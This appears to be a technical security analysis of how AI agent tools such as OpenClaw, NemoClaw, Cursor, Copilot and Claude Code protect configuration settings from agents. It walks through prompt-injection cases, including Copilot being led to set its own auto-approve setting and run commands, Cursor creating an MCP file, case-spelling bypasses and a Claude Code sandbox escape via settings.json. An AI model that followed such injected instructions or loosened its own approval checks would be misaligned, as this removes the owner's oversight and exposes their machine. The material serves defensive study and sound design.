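OpenClaw's configuration reference from June 2026 lists settings that name programs in several unrelated places. Besides the settings for MCP servers, `models.providers.*.localService` holds a command that starts a model server on the owner's machine, `browser.executablePath` names the browser to run, and `plugins.load.paths` lists files and directories from which OpenClaw loads plugins. A developer who adds support for local model servers works on a different part of the program from the guard, and can easily forget to add a line to the guard for the new setting. If that happens, the feature still works and the tests still pass, even though an agent can write the setting.

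Plugins cause a further problem because they bring their own settings. According to OpenClaw's configuration guide, OpenClaw merges the schemas of plugins and chat channels into its own schema when it loads them. According to the reference, each channel plugin describes its own settings, and no central registry holds them. The guard's developers can't list the settings of plugins that haven't been written yet. They can protect the whole branch under `plugins`, but that also blocks harmless plugin settings.

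Settings also move to new paths. The per-agent list was `agents.list` in June, and by October the documentation used `agents.entries`, where each agent's name is part of the path. After such a move, a denylist that contains only the old path no longer protects the setting, while an allowlist with only the old path blocks a change that used to work, and a user is likely to complain. Making such mistakes visible is a large practical advantage of allowlists.

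The developers could have kept the denylist and automated its upkeep. They already had a command, `config:docs:check`, that detects outdated documentation by comparing a hash of the documented settings with the current schema. A similar check could block a release until somebody has marked each new setting as open or closed to agents. It would work for OpenClaw's own settings, but not for those of outside plugins.

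### The allowlist of April 2026

In version 2026.4.23, the developers switched to an allowlist that fails closed. According to Miggo, they replaced the constant `PROTECTED_GATEWAY_CONFIG_PATHS` with `ALLOWED_GATEWAY_CONFIG_PATHS` and rewrote the guard to refuse any change to a path not on the new list. The tool refused such changes before sending the gateway a write request.

The advisory describes the settings an agent may change as a narrow group covering prompts, models and mention gating. Mention gating determines whether an agent responds to every message in a group chat or only to those that mention it. OpenClaw requires a mention by default.

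These settings are safer than the ones the allowlist blocks, but an attacker could still exploit them. If an injected agent turns off the mention requirement, it starts to process every message in the group, including those from people who couldn't reach it before, and any of these messages could carry another prompt injection. Switching to a weaker model could also help an attacker. OpenClaw's guide recommends strong modern models for agents that respond to outside requests through hooks, which suggests that weaker models are easier to mislead. A lasting change to a prompt could carry an attacker's instructions into later conversations, depending on which prompt settings the allowlist includes.

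The allowlist also blocked many changes that an owner might want an agent to make. An agent could no longer connect a new chat channel, change how often it performs its regular check-in, or make OpenClaw keep records of scheduled jobs for longer. The owner had to make these changes through the command line or the browser interface.

An agent could also avoid the guard by editing the configuration file with a shell or a file-editing tool instead of the `gateway` tool, provided the tool it used could reach the file. The gateway watches this file and automatically applies edits that pass schema validation. For a single trusted owner, OpenClaw allows commands on the host without approval by default, which the developers describe as intentional. The allowlist therefore gave little protection in the default setup. It mattered most to owners who had restricted both commands and file access and expected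 those restrictions to last.

### Different ratings for the same guard

The two April flaws affected the same guard, but the advisories rate them differently. OSV's catalogue entries, *CVE-2026-45001* and *CVE-2026-45006* (2026), add ratings by VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE numbers. The scores use versions 3.1 and 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

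| | Fixed in 2026.4.20 | Fixed in 2026.4.23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project's advisory | GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc | GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr |
| Advisory's score | 6.0, medium (CVSS 4) | 8.8, high (CVSS 3.1) |
| Catalogue entry | CVE-2026-45001 | CVE-2026-45006 |
| VulnCheck's score | 6.0, medium (CVSS 4) | 7.7, high (CVSS 4) |
| VulnCheck's class of weakness | Missing authorization | Incomplete denylist |

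The advisory for the earlier fix rates the flaw "medium" because an attacker can't take over a gateway remotely without authentication. The advisory for the later fix states that only the owner's agent can reach the tool, but rates the flaw "high" because OpenClaw treats the model as untrusted and this guard is the explicit boundary between the model and the operator.

VulnCheck makes the same assumptions about how an attacker gets in for both flaws, so its two ratings differ only in the expected damage. It rates the earlier flaw's impact as high on system integrity, low on confidentiality and none on availability, and the later flaw's impact as high on all three.

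This difference in ratings is hard to justify. The settings in the earlier advisory included plugins and MCP servers. Either can run code, and code running under the gateway's account can read the owner's data or stop the service, so the higher rating seems right for both flaws. An owner who postponed the 2026.4.20 update because of its medium rating would have underestimated the risk.

### Requests to a setup agent

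OpenClaw's developers later removed the write actions from the agent's `gateway` tool. The current tool can read the configuration, restart the gateway, start updates and clean up after them. It remains restricted to the owner, partly because the configuration can expose secrets.

The change probably came between June and early September 2026. In June, the configuration reference still told agents to look up a setting with the `gateway` tool "before edits". By 9 September, OpenClaw's documentation described only maintenance and reading.

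An agent that wants to change a setting now makes a request through a different tool, `openclaw`. OpenClaw passes the request to a built-in setup agent, formerly called Crestodian, which uses a language model to turn it into a typed operation. OpenClaw's ordinary code then checks whether the operation has approval, validates the change and writes it.

Some typed operations include checks that a general patch couldn't provide:

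- **Setting the default model:** OpenClaw tests the new model with a live request before it saves the change.
- **Creating an agent:** The approval summary names the agent that asked for the new one, and OpenClaw records that agent as the creator.
- **Installing a plugin:** For a source outside OpenClaw's own catalogue, ClawHub, the person has to acknowledge the source. If the plugin needs special capabilities, OpenClaw asks for a separate approval of those.

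Other typed operations are much more general. `config set` has fixed fields for a path and a value, but the path can point to many different settings, such as the gateway's port in the documentation's example. Most of the protection for these changes comes from the approval. The typed format does remove an ambiguity of merge patches, where null means deletion. The setup agent has to delete a setting with a separate operation, `config unset`, because setting its value to null doesn't delete it.

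The setup agent is also a language model, so a request could mislead it too. OpenClaw limits the damage by giving it only one tool that can affect the system, the one that carries out typed operations. Some programs that can run the model have their own tools, such as a shell. OpenClaw starts Claude Code, for instance, with its built-in tools disabled, and rejects programs whose tools it can't restrict this way.

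### What a person approves

When a change needs human approval, OpenClaw shows the person a proposal for it, and "Allow once" applies exactly that proposal. If validation fails or the write produces an error, the setup agent may propose one correction, which needs its own approval. The agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless change and then substitute another.

A proposal expires after 10 minutes without a decision, and the agent then has to submit a new request. Stopping the agent's run also cancels the proposal, and a late approval can't restart the run. These rules prevent someone from approving an old proposal after the circumstances have changed. The time limit is inconvenient for an agent that works overnight, because its requests will expire before the owner wakes up.

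For requests from a messaging channel, the person has to approve the change by pressing a button or sending an `/approve` command with the proposal's identifier. Replying "yes" in the chat isn't enough. Some channels have their own list of approvers, and in the others only a current owner can approve the change.

OpenClaw is more flexible about approval when the owner talks to the setup agent directly. It accepts a fixed list of clear replies, such as "go ahead". It can use a model to classify any other reply, in a separate call that contains only the owner's message and the pending proposal. The model that holds the conversation can't make this decision, so it can't approve its own proposal. If the reply is still unclear, the change remains unapproved.

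OpenClaw also has a stricter emergency mode that uses no model. When the normal agent has stopped working, the owner can send exact commands through a trusted chat, and OpenClaw matches them against fixed rules. According to the documentation, this prevents a compromised agent from being used to edit the configuration. The owner can't make requests in plain words, and some operations, such as installing a plugin, are unavailable.

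### Full Access and standing approval

Many changes take effect without human review. Each agent run has a permission mode, and a run with Full Access applies permitted changes automatically by default. According to OpenClaw's *policy as code*, the mode also determines which tools the agent has. In a read-only session, for example, OpenClaw leaves out its file-editing tools and blocks commands.

The owner can select Full Access explicitly, or OpenClaw can infer it from what an agent can already do. The inference depends on which tools the agent has, so if the owner has disabled the command tool, that tool's permissive settings don't count towards Full Access.

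Automatic approval is easier to defend when OpenClaw has inferred Full Access, because an agent that can already run any command on the machine could avoid an approval prompt by editing the configuration file itself. The prompt could still draw the owner's attention to a lasting change, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

An owner can override the default with `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges`, either for all agents or for one:

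| Value | Effect on requests from agents |
| --- | --- |
| Not set | Full Access applies permitted changes automatically, and restricted runs need a person's approval |
| `false` | A person has to approve changes even under Full Access |
| `true` | The agent has standing approval to administer the configuration |

The documentation warns that standing approval, or an explicit choice of Full Access, can authorize changes that enable code execution on the host even if the owner has denied the agent its execution and editing tools. Suppose an owner runs an agent for a family chat and denies it the command tool, but grants standing approval so that relatives can ask for new channels and reminders. An injected message could lead the agent to request a change that makes commands available, and OpenClaw could apply the change without asking anyone.

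An agent can't use an ordinary request to give itself this power. To broaden the grant, the operator must act directly or a person must approve that exact change. But once the grant exists, it covers future requests that the owner hasn't seen.

OpenClaw recommends that owners deny four tools, including `gateway`, to any agent that handles untrusted content. The recommendation doesn't mention the `openclaw` tool, through which agents now request changes, so a restricted agent could still make requests, though a person would have to approve each change. To prevent these requests, an owner would also have to deny `openclaw`, or limit the agent to a short list of allowed tools.

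The developers set the April allowlist once for everyone, so an owner who wanted an agent to add a channel had no way to permit it. The later approval system lets the owner permit almost anything, but the owner has to judge each proposal. A proposal to change the default model is easy to judge, while a `config set` on an unfamiliar path is much harder. An owner who receives many proposals a day may stop reading them, and may then grant standing approval to avoid the interruptions.

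OpenClaw could also combine the two approaches by applying a short list of low-risk changes automatically, asking a person about most others, and reserving the settings that control execution and approval for the owner's direct use. Standing approval would then be less dangerous, because it couldn't enable command execution. The developers would again have to keep a list of reserved settings up to date, but any setting they missed would still be subject to the ordinary approval rules.

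OpenClaw keeps a history for changes that nobody reviewed in advance, with up to 50,000 records for the setup agent's operations and another 50,000 for other configuration writes. It also detects direct edits to the configuration file. The records of configuration writes contain the changed paths but not the values, which keeps secrets out of the history. An owner can see when a sandbox setting changed, but has to look elsewhere for its old value.

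## NemoClaw, Cursor and the spelling of paths

A guard has to recognise a protected setting under every name accepted by the program that uses it. OpenClaw's guard had to look for its command settings under both `tools.exec` and the older `tools.bash`. Differences in capitalisation and links between files cause the same problem. A flaw of this kind let attackers change protected files in the code editor Cursor, and a reviewer found a similar mistake in a proposal for NVIDIA's NemoClaw.

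NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw and other agents inside a sandbox that limits their access to files and network connections. Another NVIDIA program, OpenShell, enforces most of those limits. NemoClaw's early preview began on 16 March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

### A frozen configuration with overrides

At that time, an owner had to recreate the sandbox to change OpenClaw's model. On 25 March, *feat* (ericksoa, 2026) proposed a way to change such settings in an existing sandbox. The proposal, pull request 940, was a proof of concept and was still open the next day. It is unclear whether NVIDIA merged it. NVIDIA's documentation from May and July describes edits to the main configuration file and doesn't mention an override file, so the design probably didn't ship in this form.

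The proposal left OpenClaw's configuration file, `openclaw.json`, frozen and put changes in a second file. A small piece of code added to OpenClaw, called a shim, merged the second file over the first whenever OpenClaw loaded its settings. In simplified form:

```text
Frozen base   { "gateway": { "token": "fixed" }, "model": "old" }
Overrides     { "model": "new" }
Result        { "gateway": { "token": "fixed" }, "model": "new" }
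```

An owner can undo every change by emptying the override file, and a faulty override can't damage the base file. But an override replaces the base value, so freezing the base file doesn't freeze its settings. The proposal protected only the `gateway` branch, which includes the gateway's authentication token. It left `tools.exec.ask`, the setting for execution approval, unprotected, although that setting comes first on the denylist OpenClaw used for its own agents.

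OpenClaw's build process had given six files their own copies of the function that reads the configuration. The first version of the shim changed only one of these files and had no effect, because the gateway used the copy in another. The later version changed all six.

### From an agent's request to a changed setting

An agent's request went through these steps:

1. The agent wrote a JSON file containing a key and a value to a request folder in the sandbox. The key was the setting's path.
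2. An OpenShell process checked the folder regularly. It discarded requests for `gateway` or any path below it and submitted the others for approval.
3. The operator's terminal showed the request with a "CONFIG" badge and the key. The operator pressed a key on the keyboard to approve it.
4. The OpenShell process merged the approved value with the earlier overrides, removed any `gateway` entry and wrote the override file.
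5. OpenClaw detected the new file and reloaded its settings. The shim removed any `gateway` entry again before merging.

The proposal reused OpenShell's existing approval screen for network connections, with the key in place of the network address. The description of the screen doesn't mention the value. The value was sent in a field named "rationale", so the screen may have shown it, but ericksoa doesn't say that it did.

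An operator who sees only `tools.exec.ask` can't tell whether the agent wants stricter approval or none at all. If the setting contains a command, the operator can't tell from the key which program will run. Approval is weak protection here because the operator has to guess the new value, which is the most important part of the change.

The operator could also change settings with the `config-set` command from the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. This command accepted only paths on an allowlist. The agent's route seems to have had only the ban on `gateway`, so an agent could request settings that the operator's command would reject. Applying the allowlist to both routes would have been safer.

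An agent might also have avoided the approval screen. The override file was in a folder that processes in the sandbox could write to, and the startup script made the sandbox's user the owner of the file. A process running as that user could probably have edited the overrides directly. The only remaining check would then have been the shim's removal of `gateway` entries.

### A ban on lower-case "gateway"

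CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, found that the proposal's ban on `gateway` was case-sensitive everywhere. The key `Gateway.auth.token` would pass the check on agent requests and survive both removal steps, which deleted only an entry spelled `gateway`. ericksoa had described the repeated checks as defence in depth, but they added no protection against this spelling because they all made the same comparison.

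CodeRabbit reported that `config-set` had this flaw too. The allowlist would probably have stopped the request there, since there is no reason to put `Gateway.auth.token` on a list of permitted paths.

Getting past the ban doesn't by itself change the token. Names in JSON and JavaScript are case-sensitive, so the merge produces two separate entries:

```json
{
  "gateway": { "auth": { "token": "fixed" } },
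  "Gateway": { "auth": { "token": "PLACEHOLDER" } }
}
```

As long as OpenClaw looks for `gateway`, it finds the original token and ignores the entry with different capitalization. CodeRabbit showed that a key could bypass the check, but not that OpenClaw would use its value. OpenClaw would use it only if it ignored case or converted names to lower case when reading them.

The extra `Gateway` entry might still stop OpenClaw from starting if OpenClaw validates the merged configuration, because it has refused to start with unknown entries since version 2026.1.20. Any other invented name would have the same effect, so fixing the ban wouldn't prevent this.

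CodeRabbit's suggested fix, converting the key to lower case before the comparison, is still worth making. It takes one extra line of code and would keep the ban effective if a later version of OpenClaw became more lenient about capitalization in key names.

### A JSON5 file and a strict parser

CodeRabbit also found that the shim read the override file, `config-overrides.json5`, with JavaScript's `JSON.parse`. The file's name suggests that people could use JSON5 features such as comments and trailing commas, but `JSON.parse` rejects them. Another version of the patch in the same proposal used a JSON5 parser.

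If the shim couldn't parse the file, it returned the frozen base configuration. This is usually a safe way to fail, but an owner who added a comment would lose every override, including any that made a rule stricter. The same could happen if OpenClaw read the file while OpenShell was still writing it. CodeRabbit recommended writing a temporary file and renaming it, as OpenClaw does with its own configuration.

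It is more dangerous when the checker and the consumer both accept a file but read different values from it. Consider a file that contains the same name twice:

```json
{ "ask": "always", "ask": "off" }
```

`JSON.parse` keeps the last value, "off", while some other parsers return the first. A checker that reads "always" would approve this file for a consumer that reads "off". The checker can prevent this by parsing the text once, checking the result and writing a new file from it. The new file contains each name only once, so the consumer reads the value that was checked.

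### Cursor's protected files

MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) describes how Cursor protected sensitive files such as `.cursor/mcp.json` with case-sensitive checks, which a path with different capitalization could bypass. That file lists MCP servers, and as in OpenClaw, an entry can name a program to start. An attacker could use prompt injection to get Cursor's agent to change the file and eventually run code on the user's machine.

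The file systems on Windows and macOS normally ignore case, as Lakera, the security company that found the flaw, explains. A different spelling therefore got past the check and still opened the protected file:

| File path in the agent's request | Does Cursor's check recognise it? | What the file system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `.cursor/mcp.json` | Yes | Opens the protected file |
| `.cursor/MCP.json`, on a case-sensitive system | No | Creates a separate file |
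| `.cursor/MCP.json`, on Windows or macOS | No | Opens the protected file |

On a case-sensitive file system, the usual kind on Linux, the check has the same mistake but the attack fails because Cursor keeps reading the lower-case file and ignores the new one. The extra `Gateway` entry in NemoClaw's merged configuration would be ineffective for the same reason.

The flaw affected Cursor 1.6.23 and earlier, and the developers fixed it in version 1.7. Cursor's advisory, which GCVE (2025) identifies as GHSA-xcwh-rrwj-gxc7, dates from early October 2025. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) gives a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and classifies the weakness as CWE-178, improper handling of case sensitivity. The score reflects that an attack is complex and requires user action. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 3 October.

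Cursor 1.7 converts file paths to a standard form and ignores case when comparing them. Lakera concludes from the incident that guardrails need to assess intent as well as syntax. That may help with other attacks, but it isn't necessary here, because Cursor's developers had already decided which files to protect, and the check failed because it didn't match a path to one of them.

Ignoring case doesn't cover every alternative spelling. In November 2025, GCVE (2025) listed another Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-64108, involving sensitive files and "NTFS path quirks". NTFS, the standard Windows file system, can for example give a file a short alias besides its full name, so two quite different strings can lead to the same file.

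### Comparing paths in the consumer's form

The general remedy is to convert a requested path to the form that the consumer uses and only then compare it with the list. Suppose the invented backup service protects `approval.ask`. Its configuration reader ignores case, accepts `confirm` as an old name for `approval`, and treats anything in quotation marks as a single name, even if it contains a dot. The service then reads five requested paths as follows:

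| Requested path | Names that the service follows | Is it the protected setting? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `approval.ask` | `approval`, then `ask` | Yes |
| `Approval.ASK` | `approval`, then `ask` | Yes |
| `confirm.ask` | `approval`, then `ask` | Yes |
| `"approval".ask` | `approval`, then `ask` | Yes |
| `"approval.ask"` | `approval.ask` | No |

A plain text comparison recognises only the path in the top row. To get all five right, the guard has to split the path into names using the service's own rules, replace old names with current ones, convert them all to lower case and compare the lists of names. If it removed the quotation marks before splitting, it would mistake the last path for the protected setting, which would only block a harmless change.

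Dots inside names can also make a guard miss a change. If the service has a protected setting at `hosts."example.org".verify`, a guard that splits the path at every dot looks for `org` inside `example` and finds nothing, so it misses the change, as OpenClaw's guard did with array entries. NemoClaw's `config-set` also split keys at every dot, so it would have created an extra level of nesting instead of setting a value under a name that contained a dot.

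Comparing whole names also avoids confusing names that start the same way. NVIDIA fixed a mistake of this kind in NemoClaw 0.0.131. Before the fix, a repair intended for a sandbox called `box1` could select an unrelated item called `box10-xyz12`. The ban on `gateway` avoided this problem because it matched only the exact name or the name followed by a dot.

A tool that converts paths to a standard form before checking them has to follow the same rules as the program that reads the configuration. If that program distinguishes between upper and lower case, a denylist that ignores case may block too much, which is seldom dangerous. But an allowlist that ignores case could accept `Backup.Label` as `backup.label`, and the tool might then store the value under a name nobody has approved. To prevent this, the tool should save the converted path or refuse any path that isn't already in the standard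 form.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw converts some non-standard spellings and rejects others. Version 0.0.131 accepts recognised variants of provider names, such as `ollama_local`, and converts them to the standard name. For some connections to NVIDIA's own model service, version 0.0.135 rejects web addresses that lead to the right place but aren't in the standard form. Rejection is probably the better choice for a configuration-change tool, since a model can read the error message and try again with the standard spelling.

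File paths also need a check for symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location. CodeRabbit found a symbolic link problem in the NemoClaw proposal and rated it critical. A startup script with full administrator rights created the override file if it was missing and then made the sandbox's user its owner. If a process in the sandbox had replaced the override file with a link to a file that didn't exist yet, the script would have created that file and given it to the sandbox's user, even though the path in the script looked normal.

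The script could refuse to continue if it found a link, as CodeRabbit suggested, but another process might add a link between the check and the write. It is safer to open the file in a way that doesn't follow links and to do all further work on the opened file. The folders leading to the file may also be links. The download command in NVIDIA's NemoClaw 0.0.134 rejects a link in any folder on the way to the destination.

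### Shields and the whole configuration file

By May 2026, NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability* had documented shields, a NemoClaw protection that didn't depend on recognising individual settings. The operator ran `shields up` on the host to lock the whole configuration file and apply a restrictive network policy. Processes in the sandbox could not raise or lower the shields, so a compromised agent could not unlock the file by finding another spelling for a setting.

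The operator had to run `shields down` before changing the configuration. This command also applied a permissive network policy unless the operator named another one. The shields stayed down by default, but the operator could set a time limit, such as 10 minutes. While they were down, the lock didn't stop an agent from editing the file either, so a short time limit and a stricter network policy were sensible precautions.

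A new sandbox also started in an unlocked state. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (June 2026) described the configuration directory as "immutable, hash-verified" and listed it among the controls that an agent can't modify. Going by the May documentation, both claims held only after the operator had raised the shields.

NVIDIA later made configuration changes from the host safer. According to a July copy of NVIDIA's *Understand Runtime Changes*, NemoClaw passed the complete new configuration to the installed version of OpenClaw for validation before replacing the old file. Because OpenClaw both checked and used the settings, this avoided a mismatch between two parsers. If validation failed, the old configuration stayed in place. NemoClaw could also stop a change that exceeded the time limit and then restore the lock.

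NVIDIA has since removed shields from NemoClaw's core, along with their commands and timers. Since version 0.0.130, OpenClaw has managed its own configuration file after the first launch, and the owner changes the file by running OpenClaw's commands inside the sandbox. An agent that can run commands there can probably change it the same way.

The main protection now comes from limits outside OpenClaw's configuration. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, OpenShell blocks connections to any address that the network policy doesn't list and keeps the raw credentials for model providers out of the sandbox. An agent that switches off execution approval still can't send data to an unlisted address. But if the owner has chosen the "Personal" policy, every program in the sandbox can connect to almost any address on the two standard web ports.

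## Coding agents that could edit their own permission settings

A coding agent can change settings without a dedicated configuration-change tool. Code editors keep many of their settings in text files inside the project folder, so an agent can change them with the tool it uses to edit source code. Anyone who contributes to the project can change them too. In 2025, security researchers showed how attackers could exploit this in GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The decisive value was the word `true` in two of the attacks and an ordinary web address in another, and none of the attacks depended on suspicious characters in a value.

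### How Copilot could switch off its own prompts

The AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot has an agent mode in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, that can edit files and run commands. In mid-2025, VS Code asked the developer to confirm sensitive actions such as running a command, but the agent could write to files in the workspace, the project folder open in the editor, without confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how an attacker could use a file edit to turn off the confirmations, a flaw identified as CVE-2025-53773.

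The workspace file `.vscode/settings.json` could contain `chat.tools.autoApprove`, an experimental setting that made VS Code approve every tool call. Ordinary releases on Windows, macOS and Linux all included it. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker put instructions in material that Copilot would read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. The developer asked Copilot about that material, and the model followed the instructions.
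3. Copilot set `chat.tools.autoApprove` to `true` in the workspace file, creating the file if it didn't exist.
4. VS Code applied the new setting immediately and stopped asking for confirmation.
5. Copilot ran the attacker's command in the terminal.

Rehberger's harmless demonstration opened the calculator. He also hid the instructions in invisible characters, but models often refused to follow them, and VS Code displays a warning about such characters.

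A character screen can't catch a change that sets `chat.tools.autoApprove` to `true`, because the screen examines strings and `true` is a boolean. Schema validation also accepts the change because the setting is supposed to hold a boolean. A path denylist that included the setting would have blocked the change, but Copilot's editing tool edited the file as text and didn't check individual settings.

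MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* gives the flaw a score of 7.8 and classifies it as command injection, which describes the outcome better than the cause. The mistake was to let the agent write the setting that governed its own approvals. A developer looking for an unescaped string would have missed this mistake, because VS Code read the boolean correctly and the terminal ran a complete command that the agent had asked for.

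VS Code let the developer review each edit and choose "keep" or "undo", but GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the editor saved the change before the review. A GitHub researcher exploited this with a different setting. He got the agent to edit the user's own settings file, outside the workspace, and replace the command that started an MCP server with one that opened the calculator. VS Code reloaded the file and ran the new command before he could review or undo the edit.

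### Microsoft's fix

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and he dates the fix to the company's monthly security release in August. Microsoft's entry in CIRCL's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate product, so VS Code users can't use the entry to check whether their version is fixed.

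According to Microsoft's release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent in VS Code 1.104, released on 11 September 2025, asks before it edits certain files. By default, these are files in common system folders, files outside the workspace, and dotfiles, whose names start with a dot and which usually hold configuration. GitHub's account of the same protection explicitly mentions configuration files.

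VS Code's `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove` setting lets users choose which files an agent needs confirmation to edit. The list has to cover the file where VS Code stores this setting. Otherwise an agent could remove a file from the list and then edit that file without asking.

Microsoft also renamed the setting used in the attack to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and deliberately didn't carry over old values. Many users had switched it on without considering the consequences, and some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. To keep using it after the update, they had to switch it on again and dismiss a warning. The change also disabled any `true` value that an attacker had left in a project under the old name.

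Rehberger pointed out that other files were just as dangerous. An agent could edit `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines commands for the editor to run, or add a malicious MCP server. Developers who use several agents often keep their settings in the same project folder, so one agent could add a command to another's allowlist. A list of sensitive files therefore has to include competing products' settings files. Asking for approval before editing any dotfile is crude, but it covers many of these files without naming each product.

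### Cursor and the file that didn't exist yet

Cursor had a rule about sensitive files before Microsoft introduced one. NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* explains that in versions before 1.3.9, Cursor's agent needed approval to edit a dotfile but not to create one. If a project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, as many don't, a prompt-injected agent could create the file and list an MCP server chosen by the attacker, which Cursor would then start.

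According to SecurityWeek, Aim Labs, which found the flaw and named it CurXecute, also said that Cursor saved suggested changes to `mcp.json` before the user accepted them. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6. An assessment dated 5 August 2025 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* found no exploitation.

The rule probably exists because editing a file can destroy somebody's work, while creating one doesn't. That reasoning suits source code, but Cursor acts on `mcp.json` the same way whether the agent created it or edited it.

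A guard based on the result would check whether a protected file will have different contents after the operation. The table compares this with a guard that checks only for edits. File creation is the case from the advisory, and the last two rows are hypothetical.

| What the agent does | Guard on edits | Guard on the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits an existing `mcp.json` | Asks | Asks |
| Creates `mcp.json` | Doesn't ask | Asks |
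| Writes `notes.json`, then renames it to `mcp.json` | Doesn't ask | Asks at the renaming |
| Deletes `mcp.json` | Doesn't ask | Asks |

Adding "create" to the list of guarded operations would fix the reported flaw but not the gaps in the bottom two rows. The developers would have to think of every operation that can change a file. Comparing the contents before and after, as OpenClaw's guard does, covers them all. Such a guard still has to recognise the protected file, which Cursor failed to do when an attacker varied the capitalisation (CVE-2025-59944).

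Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, later had a similar gap in its sandbox. According to GitLab's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), the sandbox explicitly made `settings.local.json` read-only but left `.claude/settings.json` unprotected if that file didn't exist at startup. Its folder was writable, so malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox the next time it started. Intruder lists 2.1.2 as the fixed version.

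A sandbox can prevent an agent from creating its own settings file by making the whole folder read-only, or by creating an empty settings file before the agent starts and protecting it. The empty file is less disruptive if the agent needs to write other files there.

### Settings that arrive with a project

The attacks on Copilot and Cursor required an agent to write a setting, but with Claude Code, an attacker could write the setting in advance and wait for somebody to open the project.

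Claude Code reads `.claude/settings.json` from the project's repository so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration. Anyone who can commit to the repository can edit that file. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point report three ways to abuse this. They suggest that an attacker could publish a useful-looking project or hide malicious settings in a contribution to an existing one. Reviewers often read configuration files less carefully than code.

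The earliest of the three flaws involved hooks, which in Claude Code are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Teams can use them to format code after each edit. When a user started Claude Code in a new folder, it prompted them to confirm that they trusted the files there. Donenfeld and Vanunu chose "Yes, proceed", and a hook from the project immediately opened the calculator.

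The hook did not run until they accepted, but they objected to the wording of the question. It mentioned running files "with your permission", and Claude Code asked before each shell command during a session, so they expected it to ask about the hook too. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) describes the flaw the same way. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

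In CVE-2025-59536, a project's commands ran before the user had answered Claude Code's warning. A project can list MCP servers in `.mcp.json`, and Claude Code's new warning covered them. But users could approve these servers in advance with `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, which approves all of them, or `enabledMcpjsonServers`, which approves those on a list. Claude Code also accepted both settings from the project's own settings file, so whoever supplied a server could also approve it. In Donenfeld and Vanunu's test, the calculator opened while the warning was still waiting for an answer.

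Checking the characters or type of `enableAllProjectMcpServers` would not have helped, because `true` is a legitimate value when the user chooses it in their own settings file. In a file from a stranger's project, the same value lets the stranger make that choice for the user. Anthropic's fix stops project servers from running until the user approves them, regardless of the project's settings.

CVE-2026-21852 involved `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, an environment variable that determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. A project's settings file could set this variable. Donenfeld and Vanunu routed the traffic through a proxy on their own machine and saw Claude Code send several requests before they could answer the trust question. Each request contained their full API key, the secret that identifies the paying customer. Claude Code now sends no requests until the user has accepted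 the project.

The table gives Donenfeld and Vanunu's dates, with the version numbers from The Hacker News (2026).

| | Hooks | Approval of MCP servers | Address for requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
| Took effect | After the user accepted | Before the user answered | Before the user answered |
| Reported | 21 July 2025 | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
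| Fixed | 26 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 28 December 2025 |
| Advisory published | 29 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Fixed version | 1.0.87 | 1.0.111 | 2.0.65 |

Of the two numbered flaws, the one involving MCP servers scores 8.7 and the one involving the address scores 5.3. The second scores lower because the attacker obtains data but can't run commands on the victim's machine. For a team, though, a stolen key could do more damage than you would expect from the score. Anthropic's service lets teams keep files in shared workspaces, and every key that belongs to a workspace can reach all of its files. The service didn't let users download files they had uploaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which the service treated as generated output and let them download. An attacker could also delete the team's files or run up its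 bill.

### Why a web address passes a character screen

Compare three invented addresses:

```text
https://api.example.com
https://collector.example.net
https://api.example.com/report?team=a&month=5
```

Suppose the top and bottom addresses belong to the model's provider and the middle one to an attacker. The top and middle addresses consist of letters, dots, slashes and a colon, and OpenClaw's screen for program names would treat both as file paths and accept them. It would reject the bottom address because an ampersand separates the two parts of its query. Schema validation can require an encrypted connection and a valid format, but the attacker's address meets those requirements too. The address is dangerous because an attacker controls the server, which neither check can determine from the characters.

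A tool can compare the address with a list of permitted servers instead, but it first has to parse the address to find the server name. GitHub's researcher found that VS Code skipped this step. One of Copilot's tools fetched pages from trusted sites without asking the user, and the trusted sites included any address under `github.com`. VS Code compared the whole address with a text pattern, so it also trusted `http://example.com/.github.com/xyz`, which is a page on `example.com`. The researcher used the flaw to send a GitHub access token to another site. The fetch tool now asks for confirmation before it visits an address for the first time.

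A list of permitted servers would also restrict some honest users of `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. Donenfeld and Vanunu, for example, used their own proxy to inspect Claude Code's traffic, which is a normal part of security work. Claude Code could instead accept the address from the user's or an administrator's settings and ignore it in a project's.

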